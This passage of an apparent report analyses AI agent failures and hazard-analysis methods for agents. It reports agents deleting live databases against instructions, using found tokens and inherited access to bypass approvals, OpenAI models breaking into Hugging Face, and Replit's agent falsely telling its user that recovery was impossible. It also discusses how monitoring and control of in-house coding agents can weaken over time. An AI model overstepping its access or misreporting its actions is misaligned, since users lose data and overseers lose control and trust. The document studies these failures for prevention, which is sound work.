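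If the model's choice is the whole explanation, the remedies are a better model, clearer instructions, and more training and testing on when to stop and ask. Crane said PocketOS was already using the model he considered the best on sale.

The other explanation keeps the model's choice and adds the conditions that turned it into a loss:

| Condition | Remedy it suggests | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
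| The agent guessed when it should have asked | Better training, clearer instructions | Anthropic, Cursor |
| The agent could read a file containing a token | Keep tokens out of its reach | PocketOS |
| A token for managing domains could delete databases | Limit each token to its task | Railway, PocketOS |
| The API deleted at once, with no check | A delay, or a confirmation the agent cannot give | Railway |
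| The backups sat in the volume they protected | Keep a usable copy elsewhere | Railway, PocketOS |

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. After the accident, the company added the same delay to deletions made through its API and extended it to backups.

If any one of these conditions had been absent, PocketOS would probably have had a short outage at worst. It is therefore more useful to ask which remedy would prevent the most other losses than to argue over which condition was the real cause. An event eleven days earlier helps to answer that question. On 13 April, another Railway customer (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*) tried to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one with the same API command, and deleted the one with the live data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the API skipped the 48-hour safeguard and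 deleted permanently.

A more careful model apparently would not have helped that customer, whereas a delay would have given both customers a chance to recover. The wider explanation predicts this kind of result, since a gap in an interface endangers anyone who uses it. But Railway's delay protects only Railway's customers, and an agent that searches for passwords when it gets stuck is still dangerous everywhere else, so the case supports fixing both the interface and the model.

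### Replit, Amazon and OpenAI

A similar deletion had happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it successfully. An agent's report of the damage it has done is therefore no more reliable than its explanation of why it did it.

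According to SaaStr's own account, Replit's apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data. Replit's chief executive, in a post quoted by NDTV, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company was separating test data from live data. As at PocketOS, written instructions had been the main barrier, and the provider responded by changing what the agent could access. Replit could do this quickly because it supplied both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, different companies supplied them, and each could blame the other.

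A rule that requires a second person's approval can also fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

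In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that OpenAI described publicly at Black Hat, a security conference. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) compared the agents to a colleague who gets work done by exploiting unknown flaws in the company's own security. The case differs from that of PocketOS, whose agent used a password that somebody had left accessible, because OpenAI's models got through barriers that were in place. The models' own behaviour therefore explains more of what happened, and tokens with narrower permissions would have done less to prevent it.

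### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

Official investigators can collect far more evidence than two companies are likely to publish about themselves. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

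The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing its path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left the system recognised an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was looking down at a phone for most of those 5.6 seconds.

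The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

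In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The aftermath in Arizona looks much like this, since only the operator faced charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The fit is imperfect because she did have some control. Nothing prevented her from watching the road, and the Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. But Bainbridge's half-hour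 limit on attention implies that a person alone monitoring a car that rarely errs will eventually look away. Uber had also removed the second person who might have noticed, so its decisions made her failure more likely.

At PocketOS, the agent partly filled this role. Crane's post took its title from the agent's confession, and Cooper called the agent "rogue". An agent loses nothing by accepting blame, so companies may find it even more convenient to end an inquiry by blaming an agent than by blaming a human operator.

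In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae reanalysed the published investigation of the Tempe crash and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. "Epistemic" refers to gaps in what people knew about the system and its limits. The groups are useful for reminding investigators to look beyond the software or the operator. But Macrae derived them from a single crash, which cannot show whether the same patterns recur elsewhere or how much each one contributed. The groups are also so broad that almost any accident would probably fit them.

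### Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

Analysts know how many miles Waymo's driverless taxis have driven, but they don't know the equivalent amount of use for coding agents. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) described the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

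On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued its service in cities.

Waymo's cars did well on injury-crash rates but drove into closed lanes, where their driving affected other people's work. An injury-crash rate doesn't count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. But a closure protects a crew only if drivers understand what a patrol car across the lanes means, even in an arrangement they have never seen before. Human drivers enter closures too, and the crash figures don't show whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars.

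The record also suggests that better components can contribute substantially to safety. The driving software probably accounts for much of the 82%, but not all of it, because Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and has staff who support them.

### Collections of agent incidents

Several researchers in 2026 collected large numbers of incidents to look beyond single cases. Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public repositories. They searched these by product name, tag and title, checked 950 candidates against the original reports, and kept 695. Two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

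They sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what its user had understood the task to be. The PocketOS incident is one of 60 under "no timely intervention", in which people saw the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of those, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead between points of human involvement.

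Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a deployer sets up an agent, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task when set up differently. This is probably right, but they did not test it, because they did not match incidents by model and task. They recommend that future evaluations do so. They also excluded 68 candidate incidents because the harm did not arise between an agent and the people around it, so their collection cannot be used to estimate what share of all failures arises there. Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, and about two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy.

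The collection is also incomplete. In a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified for inclusion. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents (2,775 × 23/280).

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. Its registry has 487 records, each supported by a quotation from a source. One person labelled the records, and a second could see those labels while checking them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

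Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers who had demonstrated or reported a weakness, and only five of these involved real harm. Another 92 were failures with no attacker, like the one at PocketOS, and 87 of these did real harm. InjecAgent, a widely used safety test, includes an attacker in each of its 1,054 cases, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database unprompted.

The registry also shows how easily such counts mislead. Among records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Most of this difference came from how the events had become public, so it is not strong evidence against autonomy. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from researchers who had found a weakness, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, which describe attacks and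 failures in actual use, harm occurred in 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents.

The most important finding for the argument about whole systems may be what information was missing from the sources. In 390 of the 487 records, Kumar and colleagues could not tell how any safeguard had performed, and they could not establish how much access the agent's tools had in any record. The wider explanation of PocketOS depends on these same kinds of facts, which are public in that case only because the founder and the provider argued openly.

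Smaller studies have similar weaknesses. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 incidents in working systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers classified each incident by the boundary between components where it began, which helps engineers who want to know where to add checks. But the study included only systems with at least two interacting AI components and assigned every failure to a boundary, so it could hardly have found that boundaries don't matter. *The CASE Framework* (2026) covers 62 agent failures, which language models sorted by the layer of control involved. Agreement was 0.83 under one coding protocol but only 0.64 between different models, and the first author settled the disagreements.

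None of these collections shows which remedies work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) comes closest. It classifies how organisations responded to incidents, but it includes only responses that became public and does not cover whether those responses reduced harm or prevented a repeat.

### Denominators, drama and hindsight

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times agents did the same kind of work. Suppose the registry caught every harmful failure that didn't involve an attacker. Its 87 cases would then mean about nine failures per million tasks if agents had carried out ten million tasks in that period, or about nine per billion if they had carried out ten billion. Nobody outside the companies knows which total is closer. Safeguards are even harder to judge from incidents, because news outlets rarely report on a backup that worked.

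Reporters also prefer some failures to others. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. An agent that put small errors into a company's accounts for a year might do more damage and never be reported. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who had lost a database through the same gap got one reply from an employee on a support forum.

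First reports are often wrong about causes. In May 2026, another Railway customer blamed Railway's own agent for missing data (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). Staff later found the data still in place and traced the fault to a platform-wide outage. If the customer had gone to the press first, the event might now be in a database of agent failures. The ABC report on PocketOS also wrongly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", though the two are separate companies.

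Hindsight also distorts careful investigations. In experiments published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people who had learned how an event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than did people who had not. The token at PocketOS looks like an obvious danger now, but before 24 April nobody was thinking about the file that contained it. To learn how dangerous such tokens are, someone would have to count the companies that store them and have lost nothing.

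The same problem affects organisational causes, such as the six failings that Kroll and colleagues listed, because an investigator who starts from an accident will nearly always find some of them. The Board's finding about Uber's safety culture is more than a general label because it rests on specific decisions, such as removing the second operator. It would be stronger still if investigators had examined several companies testing similar cars, without knowing which had had a fatal crash, and had picked out Uber.

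A single case can show that a loss can happen in a particular way, and much of what made the loss at PocketOS possible was already documented. Railway's documentation stated that its API deleted volumes permanently and that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Someone who had read both statements and tested the token's permissions on a spare volume could have found the hazard before the incident.

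## Analysing hazards before an agent is deployed

Hazard analysis is an organised search for dangers, such as the PocketOS token, before they cause a loss. Engineers have long used it on aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers have recently begun to try it on AI agents. Much of the work on agents uses STPA, the method built on Leveson's view that accidents are failures of control.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books an appointment at noon for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, but already has a work meeting then. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues about the change.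 This disclosure happens without an attacker and with all three tools working correctly.

### From losses to unsafe actions

Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The corresponding hazard is an outgoing email containing something its recipient should not know. The other attendees value timely news, so another loss is hearing too late that the meeting has moved. The corresponding hazard is that an attendee still expects the meeting at the old time after it has been changed.

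In standard STPA, analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. Here the user directs the agent, and the agent directs the calendar and the email service. The calendar sends back a list of events, and the agent sends the user questions and reports. The diagram can already reveal that the user has no chance to catch the disclosure if the agent asks only about the new time and never shows the email.

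Analysts then go through each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the four possibilities from the method's 2018 handbook, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. Doshi and colleagues go directly from losses to harmful behaviours without using this list, but it is easy to apply to their agent's emails:

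| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it causes harm | The agent emails a colleague about the medical appointment | Privacy |
| Not given when needed | The agent moves the meeting and emails nobody | Timely news |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces 3 pm before the calendar has accepted the change, and the change then fails | Timely news |
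| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent emails two of five attendees and stops | Timely news |

The last row suits continuous actions such as braking better than it does a single email, so in the example, a whole round of emails counts as one action.

The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The disclosure might happen because the calendar returned the appointment's title without marking it as private. A correct action can also fail to take effect, such as when the agent emails every attendee but one address is out of date. These causes need different remedies, since marking private events would not correct an outdated address.

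### Four tiers of rule

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the two losses. Emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no personal reasons unless the user authorises them, and the agent must promptly tell all the other attendees about any change. Because a model may misread or ignore requirements written into its instructions, Doshi and colleagues restate them as rules about tool calls, which separate software can check before each call runs.

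The first rule makes an event's details private from anyone who is not attending it. Information derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain anything private from its recipient. Only the user is attending the appointment, so software can keep its details out of emails to anyone else without understanding what the appointment is about. A second language model that screened outgoing emails would have to recognise from the title that the appointment was sensitive, and it might not. The second rule requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

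These rules can be enforced in four ways:

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Required | Makes sure the action happens | After a change, each attendee must get one email |
| Allowed | Lets the action through without asking | The first notice to each attendee needs no confirmation |
| Confirmed by the user | Waits for a person's decision | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

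The third tier matters because people pay less attention to approval prompts when they see too many. Under this scheme, the user gets a prompt only when the decision could lead to a loss.

The software also needs a way to identify private data. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that has only a few, optional descriptions of a tool's risks. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output can be trusted. If a label is marked "unsure", the software can ask the user. A wrong label could still let private data through, and the researchers acknowledge that labels on tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

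Derived information is harder to handle because everything a tool returns goes into the text the model works from and can influence whatever the model writes next. If the first rule is taken literally, even the meeting's new time is private, since the agent chose it because of the appointment.

The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would prevent the disclosure but cause the other loss, because it would also block the notices that the second rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or allowing emails that follow an approved template. Both are more practical for an agent whose job is to send such notices.

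### What the formal check established

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set size for one that breaks a stated rule. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were not in force, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. Useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and notifying the participants without revealing anything private.

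This is stronger evidence than a thousand runs of the agent without a leak, because the search covers rare sequences as well as common ones. But it covers only sequences within the chosen size, in a simplified description where every label is correct. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls. The check therefore shows that the rules are consistent and would block the leak if something enforced them. It does not show how often the labels would be wrong in practice or how many harmless emails the rules would stop.

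The approach also depends on the agent having a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents built for one task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. If an agent has three tools, an analyst can list every instruction it can give. But a coding agent often has a tool that runs any command a programmer could type, so an analyst can learn very little about what it can do from a list of its tools.

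### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder kind of agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses a generic AI company that uses its own most advanced model as a coding agent. They defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent could run.

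Carlucci and colleagues began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description. AI companies don't describe in one document how they control their agents, so the researchers assembled a description from safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and laws. They then checked whether each control action had someone to carry it out and feedback to guide that person.

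Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on who and what has access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use
- reporting incidents

The documents named someone who could extend a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who could cut it back. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot tell whether they did. They also note that the law already requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries.

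The STPA had three controllers: a safety and security team, the company's programmers, and the agent. One of its eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. A stop order contributes to this hazard if it arrives after the agent has done damage. The safety team may recognise the danger at once but lose time following the company's procedure for approving a stop, or the warning may wait in a queue before anyone sees it. In both cases the team gives the right order and the agent stops when told, so a search for broken parts would not find the problem.

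Agents work quickly enough to do harm before anyone reviews their work. One of the public sources behind the analysis, published by OpenAI in March 2026, gives a delay of 30 minutes before review, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A company could shorten the wait for permission to stop an agent by letting the person on duty stop it without asking anyone. Delays in noticing a problem call for faster warnings, or a limit on how much the agent can change before somebody has looked at its work.

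### Safeguards that weaken together

For their third analysis, Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, which looks for harm that could arise even when every control works as designed. Analysts divide the work into activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describe each one by up to six aspects. For the review of agent-written code, these might be:

- input: the proposed change
- output: a decision to accept or reject it
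- precondition: the automated tests have passed
- resource: the reviewer's time and attention
- control: the company's rules on what needs review
- time: the deadline for the release

The analysts then link the functions by finding where the output of one becomes an aspect of another. They ask what would happen if several functions were at the weak end of their normal range at the same time. The "resonance" in the method's name refers to harm that arises this way. For example, a slightly vague request, a slightly rushed review and a slightly late warning might each be acceptable alone but dangerous together.

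Carlucci and colleagues used six functions, and one of them, setting policies and permissions, controlled four others: how programmers gave the agent tasks, what the agent could do, how staff reviewed its code, and what triggered a warning. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the permissions and remove warning rules that had never caught a real problem. The review requirements might stay the same while the amount of agent-written code grew. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but all of them would result from the same pressure to work faster, and all would weaken the safeguards.

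A calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that permissions, review and monitoring each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of one another. Then one harmful change in a thousand gets past all three (0.1³). If each safeguard drifts until it misses three in ten, 27 in a thousand get past all three (0.3³). A manager watching only one safeguard would see its miss rate triple, while the combined rate would have risen 27-fold. If the same pressure also led all three to miss the same changes, the combined rate could reach 300 in a thousand.

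FRAM adds to Rasmussen's account of drift by mapping which safeguards share a source, and therefore where a single person could watch for drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from warning to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. These measures are more useful than a general warning about complacency because a company can record them every month.

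Two of their other patterns also concern ordinary work. In the first, a company upgrades its model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old behaviour. In the second, an agent submits code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may only check that the code matches it. Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve this, since even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account.

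Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public documents, while FRAM is meant for analysing work as done, which analysts have to observe. Without operational data, they could not say whether any company's safeguards have drifted or which hazards matter most, and they deliberately did not rank the hazards. They also dropped two patterns that had looked promising, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality.

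FRAM also assumes good faith, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers. STPA has less of this problem, because analysts can list a false report from an agent as wrong feedback, whatever the agent's motive. But listing it does not show how often an agent would lie or whether anyone would notice.

### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

STPA is usually compared with two older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component, list the ways it can fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Supporters of STPA argue that both methods overlook harm from parts that work as designed, such as the calendar agent's email tool. But a thoughtful analyst could still list "includes private information" as a way for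 the agent to fail, so tests are needed to show whether the older methods miss more in practice.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested this with 21 engineering and computing students, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision). For each method, students had two hours of training and up to two hours for the task, then agreed on one list of safety requirements for the system's software.

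| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA took. Students produced about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA in 23% more time, so they produced more requirements per minute with STPA.

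"Recall" here was the number of requirements from one method divided by the total from all three, whereas the term usually means the share of all true answers that a method finds. The three scores add up to exactly 100%. The sum would have been higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had included it only once. The methods surely overlapped somewhat, since the students were studying the same systems, so the scores look like shares of a combined count that includes duplicates. A method that encourages longer lists would then score well even if it found no new dangers. The experiment also produced only nine lists, three for each method, and did not test whether any requirement would have prevented an accident.

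A better test is whether analysts can find an accident they do not know about. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, tried this on an emergency cooling system for nuclear reactors. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on uses of STPA, describes the test as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that only STPA found the cause in some such comparisons. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's own developers and concerns very few accidents. The institute's research on digital control systems concluded that no single method was enough, and Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees.

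None of these comparisons involved a language model. Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to several kinds of machine learning in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) and found that its main steps worked with modest changes. Carlucci and colleagues also made few changes to FRAM, but they had to drop its assumption that technology behaves much more consistently than people do. Both studies show that the methods can be used on AI, but neither included a second team that analysed the same system with FMEA or fault trees.

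Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientific comparisons of STPA with traditional tools "are beginning". She started developing STPA in 2004, so the method spread through several industries well before there was strong evidence that it worked better.

### Whether different analysts agree

STPA requires judgement at every step, from choosing the losses to deciding what counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make analysts' judgements visible so that others can challenge them.

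In one study, researchers measured these differences by having analysts use STPA or one of two similar methods on two occasions, then comparing the results with each other and with a reference analysis. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but the method's consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

Researchers have tested agreement between analysts more extensively for methods that explain past accidents. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 experts spend 180 hours on such analyses and made 360 comparisons. All three methods tested gave weak to moderate correlations. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST, which rests on the same accident model as STPA. In a separate comparison of published analyses of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that sank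 in 2014, two analyses based on Leveson's model shared 65% of their causal factors, compared with 38% for two that used AcciMap.

Two analysts can overlook the same cause, so their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested the accuracy of the same three accident analysis methods in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and concluded that people need more evidence before they can use the methods with confidence.

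Combining several analyses seems to help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using a related method predicted risks poorly. Pooling the individuals' results improved accuracy significantly, and experts thought some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. If three analysts each found half the hazards independently, together they would find 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The gain would be smaller in practice, because some hazards are hard for everyone to see.

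How much disagreement between analysts matters depends on what the analysis is for. A deployer who wants to find hazards can benefit from a second analyst's different list. Disagreement is a bigger problem for a regulator deciding whether a company has found every serious hazard, because the answer may depend on whom the company hired.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which 59 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried STPA. It reports that they learned the concepts and found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But the staff pointed out that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, and the commission had no criteria for judging that competence. Because Thomas ran the sessions and co-wrote the STPA handbook, the staff's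 doubts are more informative than the favourable results.

### Cost, and analysis by language models

The commission's sessions were only an introduction. A full STPA course takes 80 hours, and Thomas recommends an experienced facilitator for every project. The analysis also grows quickly. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those can have four types of cause, so one action may lead to 16 scenarios, and the calendar agent's three tools may lead to up to 48. Raeisdanaei and colleagues give the example of a small system with 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Somebody has to write these down and revisit them when the system changes, and agents often change when their builder releases a new model.

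Language models could reduce this work. In an early trial, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable to do STPA alone, though experts working closely with it might do better than experts without it. In other early studies, people judged about half or less of a model's output to be correct.

GPT-4o scored much higher in a 2025 study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios both correct and useful.

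The scenario score is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters called all 22 correct and useful, although none would help in designing an aircraft brake. Another scenario was that a wing breaks, a component failure that older methods would easily find. The brake example also came from the published handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but using a better model would not make the raters less generous.

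Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes it harder for a model to skip part of the analysis. The tool creates an empty entry for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill the entry or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees that the model considers every combination of the controllers and actions it has listed. It does not guarantee that the list is complete or that the entries are good. Tetteh and colleagues also describe typical failures in such tools, including references to safety standards that don't exist and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool checks for these errors and will not release a finished report until someone has resolved them or recorded a reason for overriding them.

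The tool's designers also had it analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the principles they had written for it. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of 21 principles for how the tool should behave, and a weaker pair recovered 12. The results therefore depend on the choice of model, much as a human analysis depends on the analyst. This test measures agreement with the designers, who could have overlooked a hazard themselves.

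Language models seem most useful for producing candidates that people then judge. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest loss scenarios and drift patterns, and warn that the suggestions can skew what analysts consider next. Analysts also spend their time reviewing scenarios instead of writing them, and a person who has to judge 320 fluent scenarios may start approving them without much thought. The deployer could then have a long document but little understanding of the agent.

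### From hazards found to accidents prevented

Finding a hazard helps prevent losses only if someone decides that it matters, changes the system, and keeps the change in place when it becomes inconvenient. Silicon Valley Bank failed to do this after its stress test. The studies described here mostly count hazards or requirements, or compare them with an expert's list. None tracked agents after deployment to see whether those with a hazard analysis caused fewer losses.

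Such a study would have to be large, because serious losses are rare. Suppose 2% of deployments suffer a serious loss each year and hazard analysis reduces this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments with an analysis and 2,300 without. Few companies have that many agents doing comparable work.

Blind tests would need fewer resources. Researchers could describe systems as they were before a known accident, mix these descriptions with those of similar systems that had no accident, and give them to analysts without saying which is which. This would measure false alarms as well as successes and avoid the hindsight that affects most accident investigations. Deployers could also count events that are more frequent than accidents. If a company introduced rules like those for the calendar agent, it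 could record every tool call the rules blocked and have someone judge which calls would have caused harm.

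## Recommended design of agents and of human supervision

The table compares how two conscientious teams decide to run their agents once they know the hazards. The first team treats its agent as software, and the second treats it as part of a sociotechnical system.

| | Agent as software | Agent as part of a sociotechnical system |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give the agent the least access its task needs, and keep backups where its login cannot reach them | Also name who may widen that access, and give every exception an end date |
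| Review | Run automated tests, then have a second person review each change | Also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and limit how much each person reviews |
| Records | Log every tool call | Also check that a supervisor can find the decisive step in the log while there is time to act |
| Stopping | Build a stop button and a way to undo changes, and test both | Also name who may use them without asking, and accept some false alarms |
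| Staff | Train people to use the agent well | Also schedule time for supervision, and have people do some of the work without the agent |
| Failures | Hold a review that blames no individual, then fix the code or settings | Also examine deadlines, staffing and targets, and collect near misses |

The first team already meets a high standard. If PocketOS and Railway had met it, a token for managing web domains could not have deleted a database. The second team's additions mostly concern people. It measures how well reviewers check the changes they receive, rather than assuming they do it properly, and adjusts their job if they do badly.

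### Duties of builders and deployers

Human oversight is the work of noticing an agent's failures and correcting them in time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that companies tend to leave this work to users who aren't equipped to do it. Users need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and control how it works. Without the first two, a pause button is of little use, because users can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders put more effort into ways to intervene than into helping users understand the agent, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

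They ask builders to:

- let users trace any part of a result back to the steps that produced it
- provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts
- choose what information to show according to the task and the user

They ask deployers to:

- secure access to records, and set rules for handling incidents, before adopting an agent
- give supervisors the time, training and authority they need
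- arrange supervision by teams and by the whole organisation, as well as by individual users

This division follows what each company can change. A deployer can't redesign the agent's interface, and a builder can't give the deployer's programmers time to read logs. But the division leaves out companies like Railway, which neither built nor deployed PocketOS's agent. A deployer could ask the same questions of the provider of every service its agent can reach, though a small company has little power to demand answers.

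*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers a longer list of measures in six groups: adding deliberate friction, choosing which decisions need a person, monitoring supervisors' performance, training, scheduling, and designing the supervisor's role. Its central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. Neither set of recommendations was tested in a deployment.

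### Limiting what an agent can do

Narrow permissions limit how far a mistake can spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, recommends that an agent's everyday login be read-only. To change something, the agent would request a second login that covers one action on one target and then expires. The online shop's agent could count test accounts with its everyday login, but it would need a new login to delete a particular list of them.

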